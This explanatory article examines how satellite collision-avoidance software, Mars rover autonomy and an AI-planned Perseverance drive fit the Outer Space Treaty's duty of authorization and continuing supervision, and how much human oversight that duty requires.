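# Human oversight and autonomous decision-making in space operations

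## Space operations and the law that governs them

Space operations are the work of flying a spacecraft after it separates from its rocket. This includes monitoring its health, tracking its position and any objects passing near it, and sending it instructions. For decades, people on the ground made almost all the decisions. Software now makes many of them, especially decisions to move a satellite out of another object's way. The treaties that govern activity in space date from the 1960s and 1970s. They make states responsible for what their companies do there, but they do not specify how much of the work a person must do.

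### Flying from the ground

The legal scholar von der Dunk (2025), in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, describes space activities as overwhelmingly remote-controlled. Someone on Earth presses a button, and a rocket changes course or a satellite switches its broadcasting frequency. The company or agency that flies a spacecraft is its operator, and a person at one of the operator's consoles is a controller.

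Operators communicate with spacecraft by radio. Telemetry is the stream of measurements a spacecraft sends down about itself, such as its temperatures and battery charge. Tracking means measuring the position of the spacecraft and, with radars and telescopes, of other objects in space. A command (or telecommand) is an instruction sent up to the spacecraft. In NASA's guide to ground systems for small satellites, a mission operations center sends commands, monitors the spacecraft's performance and retrieves its data, and ground stations with large antennas transmit and receive the signals.

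The link between a ground station and a satellite in low orbit has gaps, because the satellite circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and is commonly in the station's view for only part of that time. Relay satellites can close the gaps, though at much lower data rates, so operators also load commands in advance for the spacecraft to carry out while out of contact. Many spacecraft also run their own subsystems with a high degree of autonomy, according to *Telemetry & Telecommand*, an introductory page from the European Space Agency. Operators have delegated some decisions to spacecraft for nearly as long as spaceflight has existed, but the kind of decision they delegate has changed.

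### Conjunctions and the odds of a collision

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. NASA's (2026) handbook of best practices for avoiding collisions divides conjunction handling into three steps.

The first step is screening. The operator produces an ephemeris, a table of the spacecraft's predicted positions that includes any planned maneuvers and usually covers the next seven days for a low orbit. A screening service compares this path with those of other objects. U.S. Space Command, the military command that keeps the main catalog of objects in orbit, does this for operators for free. Its software moves an imaginary ellipsoid along the spacecraft's path and flags any object that enters it. Most of these objects pass harmlessly because the ellipsoid is much larger than the spacecraft.

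In the second step, the operator or a firm it hires works out which of these approaches are dangerous. Distance alone is a poor guide because nobody knows exactly where either object will be. Operators therefore estimate the probability of collision (Pc), which accounts for the uncertainty about both positions.

Suppose that a satellite and a dead rocket stage will pass 300 meters apart on Friday. They would touch if their centers came within 10 meters of each other. On Tuesday the combined uncertainty about their positions, expressed as a standard deviation, is 200 meters in each direction across the line of approach. For a target this small, Pc is roughly the area of the target multiplied by the density of probability at the predicted miss distance:

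Pc ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here R is the 10 meters, σ is the uncertainty and d is the miss distance. The result is about 1 in 2,500. By Thursday, new radar measurements have halved the uncertainty to 100 meters. If the predicted miss distance is still 300 meters, Pc falls to about 1 in 18,000, although the objects will pass no farther apart. If the measurements instead reduce the predicted miss distance to 150 meters, Pc rises to about 1 in 600.

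The third step is to act, which NASA recommends when Pc exceeds 1 in 10,000. Operators have broadly converged on this threshold, though more cautious operators can choose 1 in 100,000. The controllers therefore leave the satellite alone on the first Thursday and fire its thrusters on the second, aiming to bring Pc down to around 1 in 300,000.

Operators also have to choose when to maneuver. A late maneuver has to be larger than an early one, but most conjunctions fade to a low risk as new tracking data come in, so an operator who waits will often not have to move. The handbook gives no clear rule for this choice and reports that staffing often determines it. Operators also need to screen the new path, because it may lead toward a third object. If the other object is a working satellite, its operator may be planning a maneuver too, and the two maneuvers together could cause the collision that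 each was meant to prevent. NASA advises the two operators to contact each other and agree on which of them will move.

### In, on and out of the loop

Wang (2025) argues in *Space AI*, a survey of artificial intelligence in spaceflight, that current and planned missions often exceed what continuous human oversight can manage. Wang cites Starlink, SpaceX's constellation of internet satellites, as an example because it relies increasingly on automated conjunction assessment and collision avoidance.

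Engineers and lawyers use three phrases to describe a person's role in a system's decisions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time.

NASA's handbook has examples that fit all three. In the traditional method, which NASA describes as having humans in the loop, controllers compute a maneuver on the ground, submit it for screening and then command it. NASA considers this method reliable but says it does not scale easily to large constellations. At the other extreme, some satellites can compute and execute their own maneuvers without notifying their own ground control or anyone else's. Between these extremes, NASA says an automated system must be able to pause or abort a planned maneuver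 on command from the ground. This keeps a person on the loop only if someone learns of the maneuver early enough to intervene.

### The treaties

The United Nations (2002) has published its five space treaties in a single volume. Three of them matter most here. The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October, sets out the principles. The Liability Convention of 1972 and the Registration Convention, which opened for signature in 1975, each develop one of those principles in detail.

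Four articles of the Outer Space Treaty bear on who must watch over what:

- Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, private ones included, and the activities of non-governmental entities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".
- Under Article VII, a state that launches an object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility serves for the launch, is liable for damage that the object does to another state party or its people.
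- Under Article VIII, the state that carries an object on its registry retains "jurisdiction and control" over it, and over any personnel of the object.
- Under Article IX, states must conduct their space activities with due regard to the interests of other states, and must consult before going ahead with an activity that they have reason to believe would cause potentially harmful interference.

The Liability Convention calls the states described in Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty launching states. They must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight regardless of fault, but for damage to another state's space object in orbit only if there was fault. The Registration Convention requires a launching state to enter each object in a national registry and to give the United Nations the object's basic orbit and general function. If an object has several launching states, they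 must agree which one registers it.

Article VI makes states directly responsible for what private parties do in space. This is unusual because, in general international law, a state is not ordinarily responsible for their conduct, as a working group of the International Institute of Space Law (IISL) explains in *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024).

None of the three treaties mentions automation or artificial intelligence. The closest provision is in the Registration Convention, which requires any review of that convention to take account of relevant technological developments. The treaties mention people mostly as astronauts, personnel of a space object or victims of damage. No article gives controllers a task, and they are covered only indirectly, by a clause of the Liability Convention that excludes foreign nationals from its protection while they take part in operating the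 object that harms them.

The treaties cover automated spacecraft even though they don't mention automation. The IISL working group describes the treaty principles as designed for human decision-making but still treats them as binding on activities that use AI. Von der Dunk explains that the drafters had no need to name the technology because law has always addressed people and governed technology through the people who use it. Von der Dunk expects AI to strain this approach as it becomes less clear that humans are the ultimate decision-makers, but adds that much depends on what counts as AI. Preprogrammed computers are already crucial to most space activities, whereas systems that learn or decide for themselves were extremely rare in orbit as of 2025, if they operated there at all. Software that plans a maneuver whenever the collision probability (Pc) exceeds a fixed threshold is much closer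 to the preprogrammed kind, even if few people monitor it.

### Licences and guidelines

National laws and documents that are not binding by themselves supply the detail that the treaties lack. A growing number of countries have passed space laws, and in 2013 the UN General Assembly adopted recommendations on what such laws should cover. According to von der Dunk, all the national laws require private operators to obtain some form of authorization, with conditions on the safe use of technology. Regulators also control operators through radio licensing. In the United States, a private operator needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission before its satellite or ground station may transmit.

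NASA's handbook is not binding, at least on operators outside NASA. NASA presents it to them as an example of responsible practice and defers to the regulatory agencies. Such advice becomes legally binding when a regulator writes it into a licence. The main international forum is the Legal Subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. A paper for its members, IISL's *2026 Annual Space Law Symposium* (2026), lists the authorization and supervision of space activities first among the questions that the growing number of satellites raises.

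### Supervision and oversight

People often confuse supervision with oversight. A state supervises the companies and other private bodies whose space activities it answers for. It licenses them, asks for reports and can withdraw its permission. A person, such as a controller, oversees an automated system by watching, approving, correcting or stopping it.

People can control a satellite's maneuvers without a regulator overseeing them, and the reverse is also possible. In 2026, The Space Review described HEO, an Australian company that operates a second-hand satellite, Continuum-1. HEO directs the satellite's maneuvers, and in February 2026 used it for rendezvous and proximity operations, which means deliberately flying close to another object. But Australian law does not provide for licensing the continuing operation of satellites bought second-hand from abroad, and the Australian Space Agency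 has no standing to ask HEO about those maneuvers. Conversely, a regulator could examine a constellation's software before launch, read its logs every month and have the power to order changes, while no controller approves or even sees the individual maneuvers.

Article VI gives the duty of supervision to the state, but it was never the state's job to check in on each satellite. Confusion usually starts from the word "supervision". In *AI in orbit*, the law firm Taylor Wessing raises the concern that a state may be unable to supervise an opaque AI, as if the AI were what the state had to supervise. In *Constellations Podcast Episode 239*, from Kratos, a company that sells satellite ground systems, the guest Jesus Bernal argues that continuing supervision made sense when "a human was checking in regularly" and fails once thousands of satellites decide faster than anyone can review. Bernal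 describes well how oversight breaks down, but the state's supervision does not necessarily break down with it.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty applies supervision to the "activities" of private entities, so if software carries on the activity, a state might have to concern itself with the software. An operator that cannot explain what its own satellites will do also has little to tell its regulator, so a failure of oversight by the operator can lead to a failure of supervision by the state. The treaty does not define "continuing supervision", and how far the term covers software is a matter of interpretation.

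The legal question is whether the law requires only state supervision of the company or also human oversight of the spacecraft, and how much of each. If it requires only supervision, a state may license a constellation that flies with no human in or on the loop, provided that the state supervises the company properly. If the law also requires oversight, the same constellation puts the state in breach, however well it supervises the company.

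## Degrees of autonomy and where the human decision goes

A satellite that turns its solar panels toward the Sun when its battery runs low is automated, but few engineers would call it autonomous. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) quotes NASA's definitions, in which automation runs a system by "a pre-planned set of instructions", while autonomy is a system's capacity to achieve goals "while operating independently from external control". Collision avoidance falls in between. The software follows a collision probability (Pc) threshold that someone set in advance, but nobody outside tells it when to fire the thrusters or in which direction.

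Hobbs and colleagues wrote for a working group of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The group defined autonomy as "some level of decision-making authority that resides within the system". People delegate this authority and set its bounds. This definition suits a legal inquiry better than NASA's, which treats autonomy as a capacity of the machine, because authority has to come from someone.

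### The published scales

*Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) treats autonomy as a sliding scale instead of defining it. The scale runs from the automation of repetitive tasks to complete independence, and the paper divides it into six levels modeled on the ones carmakers use for self-driving.

| Level | What the spacecraft does by itself | What it still needs from the ground |
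|---|---|---|
| 0. Basic controllability | Switches to a protective "safe mode" when something goes wrong | All analysis and all other commands |
| 1. Ground systems assistance | Reports on its own condition and surroundings | All commands |
| 2. Advanced assistance | Forecasts risks and works out ways to deal with them | A command to start any action |
| 3. Partial automation | Acts on its own plans for faults and risks, and proposes plans for the mission | Approval of mission plans |
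| 4. Full automation | Makes and carries out mission plans, then reports the results | Regular monitoring |
| 5. Autonomous | Sets its own mission parameters and reports on request | Occasional monitoring |

Ground approval is therefore no longer needed for faults and risks from Level 3, or for the mission itself from Level 4. A conjunction is a risk, so from Level 3 upward a satellite may move to avoid one without ground approval.

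However, approval from the ground need not come from a person. A companion paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025), applies the same six levels to constellations and adds a separate scale for ground systems. At Level 3 of the ground scale, software on Earth can act on its own plans for faults and risks without human approval. If an operator pairs a Level 2 satellite with a Level 3 ground system, the satellite maneuvers only on command, but no person has approved the command. A regulator who asked only about the satellite's level would wrongly conclude that somebody on the ground was deciding.

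Baker and Phillips concede that their descriptions contain undefined terms that can be interpreted flexibly, and that the levels offer little help in designing a spacecraft. They meant the levels for explaining satellites to lawmakers, officials and the public. Giving each spacecraft a single level also hides differences between its tasks, since the same satellite may avoid debris by itself but wait for permission to photograph anything. The aviation industry has dealt with this by defining its levels separately for each of a pilot's tasks, such as navigating or communicating.

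The earlier scales from Hobbs and colleagues measure readiness and trust. The nine readiness levels track how mature an autonomous system is, from an idea without any code to a system that has succeeded in several space programs. The nine trust levels range from a design whose performance its own designer finds acceptable to one that the whole community of operators accepts and understands. People risk overconfidence when they trust a system more than its readiness warrants. Neither scale specifies who decides, so a collision-avoidance program could reach the top of both and still wait for a controller's approval every time.

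### Onboard computing and shared plans

In the space industry, "autonomous" usually means that a satellite calculates, chooses and carries out its maneuvers on board. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues from NASA, SpaceX and two other organizations, calls this usage incomplete and misleading. When a satellite is in nearly constant contact with the ground, information on board is available on the ground almost at once, and vice versa, so it makes no difference where the calculating is done. The paper argues that what matters is whether the data behind a maneuver, and the decision to make it, can reach other operators and the screening service in time. If two operators don't share their plans, their satellites can maneuver into each other regardless of where the maneuvers are calculated.

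Newman and Hejduk (2024) conclude in *Automating Maneuvers* that true autonomy is incompatible with operating spacecraft, because no constellation can fly safely without information from outside it. In their account, the degree of autonomy depends on whether the calculations use outside information and whether people review and approve individual actions.

The objection is mostly about safety, which is separate from the question of what the law requires of people. An operator could publish every planned maneuver within a minute without a human looking at any of them. This would meet the concern about shared plans but leave the legal question unresolved.

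### One decision from detection to thrust

In the earlier example, a dead rocket stage will pass close to a satellite on Friday. There are six steps between first sighting the stage and firing the satellite's thrusters, and the traditional mission and Starlink divide them differently between people and software.

| Step | Traditional mission | Starlink |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Military tracking sensors | Military sensors and the satellites' own cameras |
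| Cataloguing | The 19th Space Defense Squadron | The squadron and SpaceX's software |
| Screening | The squadron, every eight hours | The squadron and SpaceX's own platform |
| Risk assessment | Analysts | Software on the satellite |
| Choice of maneuver | The operator's staff | Software on the satellite |
| Thrust | A controller sends the command | Software on the satellite |

The 19th Space Defense Squadron, the US military unit that screens for conjunctions, sends the operator a Conjunction Data Message when it finds one. The message contains the predicted positions and velocities of both objects at closest approach, and the uncertainty in each. Until then, the operator's staff have done nothing except submit an ephemeris.

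In a traditional mission, people take over at this point. NASA has one team of analysts for its uncrewed spacecraft and another for the International Space Station and its visitors, while many operators elsewhere buy the analysis from a specialist firm. Newman and Hejduk warn that the probability of collision (Pc) alone is often not enough. Analysts also consider the geometry of the encounter and how well the other object has been tracked, because a maneuver planned on poor data can make the approach riskier. The operator then weighs the collision risk against other risks to the spacecraft, such as a thruster that may not perform, before choosing a maneuver and having it screened. At the European Space Agency, several teams typically start work when Pc exceeds 1 in 10,000. Oktenli (2026) points out in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* that crossing this threshold starts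 the preparation of a maneuver but does not command one.

A Starlink satellite handles the last three steps itself, in a cycle that Hejduk and colleagues described in 2023. SpaceX gives each satellite a master trajectory to follow while it climbs to its working orbit or descends from it, and a small box to stay inside while it is in that orbit. About every ten minutes, the onboard software recalculates the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours. If the satellite is going to drift out of its box, the software plans a maneuver to keep it inside.

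The software then checks the resulting path against the Conjunction Data Messages that SpaceX has uploaded. SpaceX has the squadron screen a very large volume around each satellite, so the messages amount to a snapshot of everything near its orbit. The software can therefore test maneuvers that nobody has submitted for screening. If a path is too risky, the software alters it and tests again until it finds one that meets the safety standard.

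The software's trajectory planner may change any maneuver more than 12 hours away, or more than three hours away if the satellite is climbing or descending. After that, the plan locks and only the collision-avoidance component may change it. The satellite sends the details to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity. A satellite in its working orbit typically maneuvers within about five hours of the plan becoming final, and a climbing or descending one within about an hour.

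A person could in principle read a plan during those hours and object to it. In a presentation to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that the fan site Tesmanian quoted, SpaceX wrote that its satellites evaluate risk and plan avoidance maneuvers "without human input", and that humans remain "in an oversight role, as an added measure of safety". Starlink also keeps collision-avoidance staff on call around the clock to coordinate with other operators, but this does not by itself put a human on the loop, because staff can answer those calls without watching the plans.

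Starlink is the standard example of an autonomous constellation, but its collision avoidance needs only Level 3, "partial automation", on the scale from Baker and Phillips. The satellites respond to collision risks without approval, while SpaceX decides where they fly.

### Automated monitoring

Since 2023, the information going into this cycle has become much more current. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, an announcement from early 2026, describes a tracking system built from its satellites' star trackers, small cameras used to determine a satellite's orientation from the stars. Nearly 30,000 of these cameras detect other orbiting objects crossing their fields of view about 30 million times a day. Software calculates orbits from these sightings, predicts each object's path and issues Conjunction Data Messages within minutes.

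SpaceX shares the results through a screening platform that is free to other operators who submit their own ephemerides. According to Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*, operators typically get results less than a minute after submitting a trajectory, and SpaceX updates its satellites' positions on the platform every hour. The Stargaze announcement gives no new figures for the ten-minute cycle or the 12-hour lock, so the 2023 description is still the best account of how the satellites decide.

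SpaceX illustrates the change with an event from late 2025. A Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 meters from another company's satellite, a safe distance. Five hours before the approach, the other satellite maneuvered, which cut the expected distance to about 60 meters. Its operator was not sharing ephemerides. Stargaze detected the change and sent out new messages, and within an hour of the detection the Starlink satellite had planned its own maneuver. SpaceX argues that the response might have failed if observations had been less frequent, if screening had taken longer, or if the reaction had "required human approval".

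The case is persuasive about observation and screening, because with a screening every eight hours, the warning could easily have arrived after the satellites had passed each other. It is less persuasive about human approval. The satellite reacted with roughly four hours to spare, and a controller on duty could have read and approved one plan in much less time. Approval would have been hard to fit in only if the controller had been asleep, out of contact with the satellite or busy with hundreds of other plans.

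Stargaze also moves work that governments used to do into SpaceX. The company's software can now take a conjunction from detection to thrust, although SpaceX still uses the military screening as well. The US Commerce Department has set up a civilian service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), to give satellite operators safety warnings. Oktenli reports that by August 2026 it had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites between them, and national government accounts from ten countries. It was still in pilot mode, which Jewett (2026) attributes to budget uncertainty.

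TraCSS supplies information and leaves the maneuver to the operator. Oktenli wants that division built into the design, with message formats that keep observations, estimates, and recommendations separate. Otherwise, a shared alert could become a maneuver policy for every operator that connects it to its satellites.

### A thousand maneuvers a day

SpaceX (2026) reports to the FCC every six months on the state of its constellation. The report of July 1, 2026 covers December 1, 2025 through May 31, 2026. Over those 182 days, the first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance maneuvers and the second generation made 142,015. The total was 207,152, or about 1,140 a day, which is one every 76 seconds.

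SpaceX's low threshold accounts for some of these maneuvers. Its satellites maneuver when Pc exceeds 3 in 10 million, which is less than 1/300 of the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000, and they apply further criteria based on miss distance. The company does not say how many of the maneuvers would have met the usual threshold, but the number must be far smaller because most conjunctions are low-risk. SpaceX's caution is therefore one reason people cannot easily approve each maneuver.

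Suppose that SpaceX wanted a person to approve them anyway and allowed ten minutes for each. That would take about 190 hours of work a day:

1,138 maneuvers × 10 minutes ≈ 11,400 minutes ≈ 190 person-hours

This work would take 24 people working eight hours a day without a break, every day of the year, or about 33 people on an ordinary 40-hour week. SpaceX could hire that many, so the amount of labor is a weaker argument against human approval than it seems from the number of maneuvers.

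Timing is a bigger problem. If the satellites still recalculate every ten minutes, a reviewer who takes ten minutes over a plan may finish just as the software replaces it. SpaceX could freeze each plan while someone reviews it, but then the satellite would be slower to respond to new tracking data.

Approving maneuvers also covers only a tiny part of what the software decides, because it far more often decides not to maneuver. The fleet has about 9,800 satellites, estimated from SpaceX's averages of 36 maneuvers a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation satellite. At one check every ten minutes, they make some 1.4 million checks a day, nearly all of which end without an avoidance maneuver. If the software wrongly judged an approach to be safe, reviewers would never see the case because there would be no maneuver to approve. Spending ten minutes reviewing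 each check would take more than 29,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Human approval is not feasible for these checks, so an operator would have to look for such errors by testing the software or sampling its records.

Some human contact between operators remains. SpaceX coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months, or less than once per 200 maneuvers. Where another constellation's satellites pass through its own, SpaceX typically agrees with the other operator on which of them moves early and which moves late, so they don't need to talk each time.

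### The distance to Mars

In low orbit, a radio signal takes a few thousandths of a second to reach a satellite overhead. Contact can be intermittent, but the signal delay is too short to prevent a controller from approving a maneuver. Hobbs and colleagues attribute the pressure for autonomy there to a shortage of ground stations and to operators' inability to recruit and train people fast enough to keep a control room for every spacecraft. In deep space, the reason is distance. Mars is on average 225 million kilometers away, so a signal takes about 12 and a half minutes to get there. When the planets are far apart, it takes 20 minutes or more, and a rover that sent a question to Earth would wait at least 40 minutes for an answer.

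Perseverance, the rover that NASA landed on Mars in February 2021, has had to make some decisions alone for this reason. Planners on Earth choose waypoints, but no human can intervene in time while the rover is moving, so a system called AutoNav steers between the waypoints by photographing the ground and mapping hazards along the way. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the mission for NASA, reports in *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) that the rover has used AutoNav for more than 90% of its distance, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004.

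Since October 5, 2023, the rover has also adjusted its own schedule. Before then, the ground team set the time of each activity in advance, as *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) explains. The On Board Planner now reschedules activities on the spot, based on how long they actually take and on current conditions. It has cut the rover's idle time and, according to *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026), raised its scientific productivity by more than 10%.

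In December 2025 JPL let an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, choose the waypoints too. Engineers gave it orbital images, slope data and what they had learned from years of driving the Perseverance rover. Claude marked out a route in ten-meter segments, criticized and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10.

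JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", which is true of the first draft. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided the route more finely there.

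A system's sophistication is therefore a poor guide to who approves its decisions. The most advanced AI in these cases had a human in the loop, while far simpler software on the rover and on Starlink's satellites acts without one.

The December drives were planned on Earth, where people had done this work for 28 years and could take as long as they liked, so signal delay does not explain them either. JPL's engineers expect Claude to halve route-planning time, so the gain is in labor, much as it is for a large constellation. AutoNav has to steer by itself because of the delay, but the delay is no reason to take people out of the planning done before the rover sets off.

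A regulator's options depend on which of the two reasons led to people being removed. No rule could enable someone on Earth to approve each turn of a rover's wheels. But the number of decisions in low orbit depends on how many satellites a company launches, how cautious a threshold it sets and how many controllers it employs. A regulator could require human approval for a small class of these maneuvers, such as those close to a crewed station, and leave the rest to software.

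### Thresholds, code and procurement

Oktenli argues that software that goes straight from a collision probability (Pc) estimate to a maneuver treats a measurement as an order to act. The maneuver still depends on human judgment, but people exercised that judgment months or years earlier, when they wrote the code, chose the configuration settings and decided what to buy.

Starlink's cycle contains many judgments of this kind. People at SpaceX chose 3 in 10 million and the accompanying miss-distance criteria, as well as how small a satellite's box should be, how far ahead the software looks and when the plan locks. They also accepted that a maneuver will sometimes cause a new conjunction beyond the 12-hour window, requiring the satellite to maneuver again. Changing one of these settings can alter the behavior of thousands of satellites at once, so whoever approves the change has more influence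 over where the satellites fly than any controller on shift.

Some of these people do not work for the operator. A contractor, Emergent Space Technologies, supplied the maneuvering software for the four satellites of NASA's Starling experiment. An agency that buys such a system also gets the supplier's choices, except those it thinks to specify or can change.

Decisions made in advance are not necessarily worse. Engineers who set a threshold have time to test it, and the software will apply it the same way at any hour. Controllers in a traditional mission also mostly follow thresholds that other people set. Oktenli asks for explicit limits on what a system may do without human approval, but does not ask for a person to approve every small correction, which could itself be dangerous at the speed and scale of a large fleet.

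Controllers can depart from the threshold. Two conjunctions with the same collision probability may need different responses if the tracking data are stale in one of them, if the other object carries a crew, or if the satellite has little fuel left. A controller who notices can wait for another radar pass or telephone the other operator. Software will make the same allowance only if someone anticipated the situation and programmed it in.

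## The state's duty of authorization and continuing supervision

The duty to supervise private space activity came from a compromise between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the negotiations over the Outer Space Treaty, the Soviet Union wanted to restrict space to states, while the United States wanted private entities to be free to operate there. Goehring, in a law-journal article on the duty, describes Article VI as the compromise, under which private entities may operate in space but their states are directly responsible for what they do.

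The wording of this duty was almost entirely Soviet. Jack Wright Nelson, a law professor, recounts the negotiation in Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), drawing on a 1967 account by two NASA lawyers. The American draft had nothing comparable, and the US delegate accepted the Soviet text after asking for one change, from "bodies corporate" to "entities". The Soviet delegate agreed, and debate on the sentences about companies ended there. The drafting history therefore contains little evidence of what the negotiators meant by supervision. The general purpose is clearer, because two Soviet jurists, Zhukov and Kolosov, later wrote that a country could let companies into space, but that other countries should have to deal only with its government.

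### Three sentences and their disputed terms

The first sentence of Article VI makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out. It also requires states to ensure that these activities conform to the treaty. The second sentence puts the duty of authorization and continuing supervision on "the appropriate State Party". The third makes both international organizations, such as the European Space Agency, and their member states that have joined the treaty responsible for complying with it.

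The treaty defines none of the important terms. "National activities" could mean what a state's nationals do, what anyone does from its territory, or some combination, and the IISL working group reports that lawyers have not settled which. On the traditional view, a state answers for everything its nationals do in space. Nelson also describes a rival reading, defended by Curtis Schmeichel and Steven Bartz, that takes "national activities" to mean activities of the nation, which covers only conduct that general international law would attribute to the state anyway. On this reading, a state would still have to authorize and supervise its companies, but purely private activities might not have to conform to the treaty.

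Nelson thinks this loophole matters less in practice than it seems to. A state cannot lawfully authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and if it overlooks a violation, other states can accuse it of failing to supervise. This reasoning works well for Nelson's own example, an arms manufacturer that tests weapons on the Moon, because an attentive government would notice. It works less well for software, because even after a state examines a constellation's software thoroughly, the satellites could do something the treaty forbids that no reasonable examination would have revealed. The state would be responsible under the traditional reading, but might not be under the rival one, since it authorized something lawful and supervised it properly.

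The treaty also does not specify which state is the appropriate one. Most writers assign the duty at least to the state with jurisdiction over the space object, which under Article VIII is the state that registered it. The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on national legislation* (resolution 68/74, 2013) more broadly recommended that states supervise space activities carried out from their territory and those of their citizens and companies elsewhere, but consider holding back where another state already exercises jurisdiction.

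In ordinary English, "continuing" supervision lasts as long as the activity does, whereas "continuous" supervision has no breaks. The treaty's use of "continuing" favors a lenient reading, but one adjective is weak evidence of what the drafters meant. They wrote "international organizations" in Article VI and "international intergovernmental organizations" in Article XIII, and Nelson is confident that they meant the same thing by both.

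### Whether Article VI binds companies

Some American lawyers doubt that Article VI obliges a company to do anything. Montgomery (2018), a former lawyer for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, argues that the article is not self-executing, meaning that it has no force in federal law until Congress passes legislation to carry it out. If Congress has passed no law on manufacturing in orbit, for instance, a company may build a factory there without authorization, and the FAA may not cite Article VI to block the factory's launch.

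Montgomery went further in 2017 testimony to a House subcommittee. According to Goehring's summary, she argued that Article VI imposes no real obligation because it leaves the United States free to choose which private activities it authorizes and supervises, and that most of the treaty's other obligations apply only to states. In *Senate Hearing on Reopening the American Frontier* (2017), a post on her blog Ground Based Space Matters, she praised another witness, Jim Dunstan, for making some of the same points about self-execution. According to testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, authorization and supervision are only subsidiary parts of the article, and a state that neglects them "merely increases the risk" of liability for damage.

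Goehring replies that a state must authorize and supervise but may choose how. Most treaties leave each state to decide how to make the people under its authority comply. Article VI specifically requires authorization and continuing supervision, so that other states can be confident that private activity follows the rules, but it sets no method or standards for either. The word "shall" supports Goehring. If neglecting supervision only raised a state's risk of paying for damage, the second sentence of Article VI would add very little to Article VII, which already makes launching states liable.

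Montgomery may still be right about self-execution, but that point concerns what an American agency may do to an American company. The United States is still bound to the treaty's other parties, because a state generally cannot use gaps in its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. If a company flies an automated repair craft that no agency had the power to license, the United States has broken Article VI, even though the company may have broken no federal law.

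### The argument that autonomy breaches the duty

If states may choose their means of supervision, they might seem free to license satellites that fly themselves. The opposing argument has four steps:

1. Private activity in space needs continuing supervision by a state.
2. Supervision means that a human authority can follow the activity and correct it as it happens.
3. Autonomous systems make decisions too fast for anyone to do this.
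4. A state that licenses such systems is therefore in breach of Article VI.

Few lawyers other than Montgomery would dispute that private activity needs supervision. The idea that supervision means correcting things as they happen is weaker, because states do not supervise that way. In resolution 68/74, the UN General Assembly gave "a system of on-site inspections or a more general reporting requirement" as examples of supervision. It suggested that states enforce their rules with penalties or by suspending or revoking the authorization. An inspector who visits once a year cannot stop a maneuver on another day, and an official who reads reports will learn of it only later.

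The resolution is good evidence of what governments thought continuing supervision could look like, because it followed several years of work by a UN group on national space laws. But it is not conclusive, since its preamble states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaties, and the Assembly adopted it years before any constellation made a thousand avoidance maneuvers a day.

Traditional missions are a bigger problem for the argument, because the controller who commands a maneuver works for the operator, and no government official is present to countermand it. If Article VI required a state authority to be able to correct each maneuver as it happened, states would have been in breach over almost every private satellite ever flown, automated or not.

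A weaker version of the argument is that the state need not correct anything itself as long as someone at the company can do so when the state asks. The state's supervision would then depend on the company's own oversight, so automation that removed that oversight would also undermine the supervision. This version has some merit, because a regulator gains nothing by ordering a company to stop a maneuver that nobody there knows about.

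Márquez Carrasco, a professor who commented on Nelson's post, proposes a similar link between the state and the company. She reads Article VI as a duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable and proportionate measures. States perform this duty largely by making companies assess their own risks, run internal compliance systems and report openly. Such a standard could require human oversight where the risk was high enough, but it would not require a person to approve every satellite maneuver.

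Whether satellites act too fast for people to correct an activity depends on whether the activity is a single maneuver or the operation of the whole constellation. A person may be too late to stop one maneuver but still able to change how the satellites behave the next day. An operator can load new software or lower the collision probability at which its satellites maneuver, and a regulator can order it to make these changes. On a large constellation, one such change corrects thousands of satellites. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires supervision of "activities", a word that fits running a constellation for 15 years better than firing a thruster once.

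This kind of correction often comes after something has gone wrong, and it cannot undo a collision. It also requires people to know what to change. They do when the software follows a fixed threshold, but when it has learned its behavior from data, engineers may be unable to trace a bad decision to anything they can adjust, and may have to withdraw the software altogether. Taylor Wessing's concern about opaque AI is strongest here, because a state that cannot find out why a system fails will struggle to tell the operator what to fix.

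Martin and Freeland, two space lawyers writing for the news site SpaceWatch.Global, say that private activities need authorization and supervision even when they use AI agents, and that human intervention will "undoubtedly be required beyond the initial programming". They don't specify the kind of intervention or derive the requirement from the treaty's wording. They also leave open which decisions need ongoing human oversight, so they can hardly mean that a person must approve every decision.

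On a modest reading, Martin and Freeland require people to keep checking what satellites do and to be able to change the software, so a company could not write its software, launch its satellites and then leave them unattended. The word "continuing" gives this reading some support, because a state that could never change anything would be watching the activity more than supervising it. Starlink would meet the requirement easily, because SpaceX has staff on call and can change its satellites' settings.

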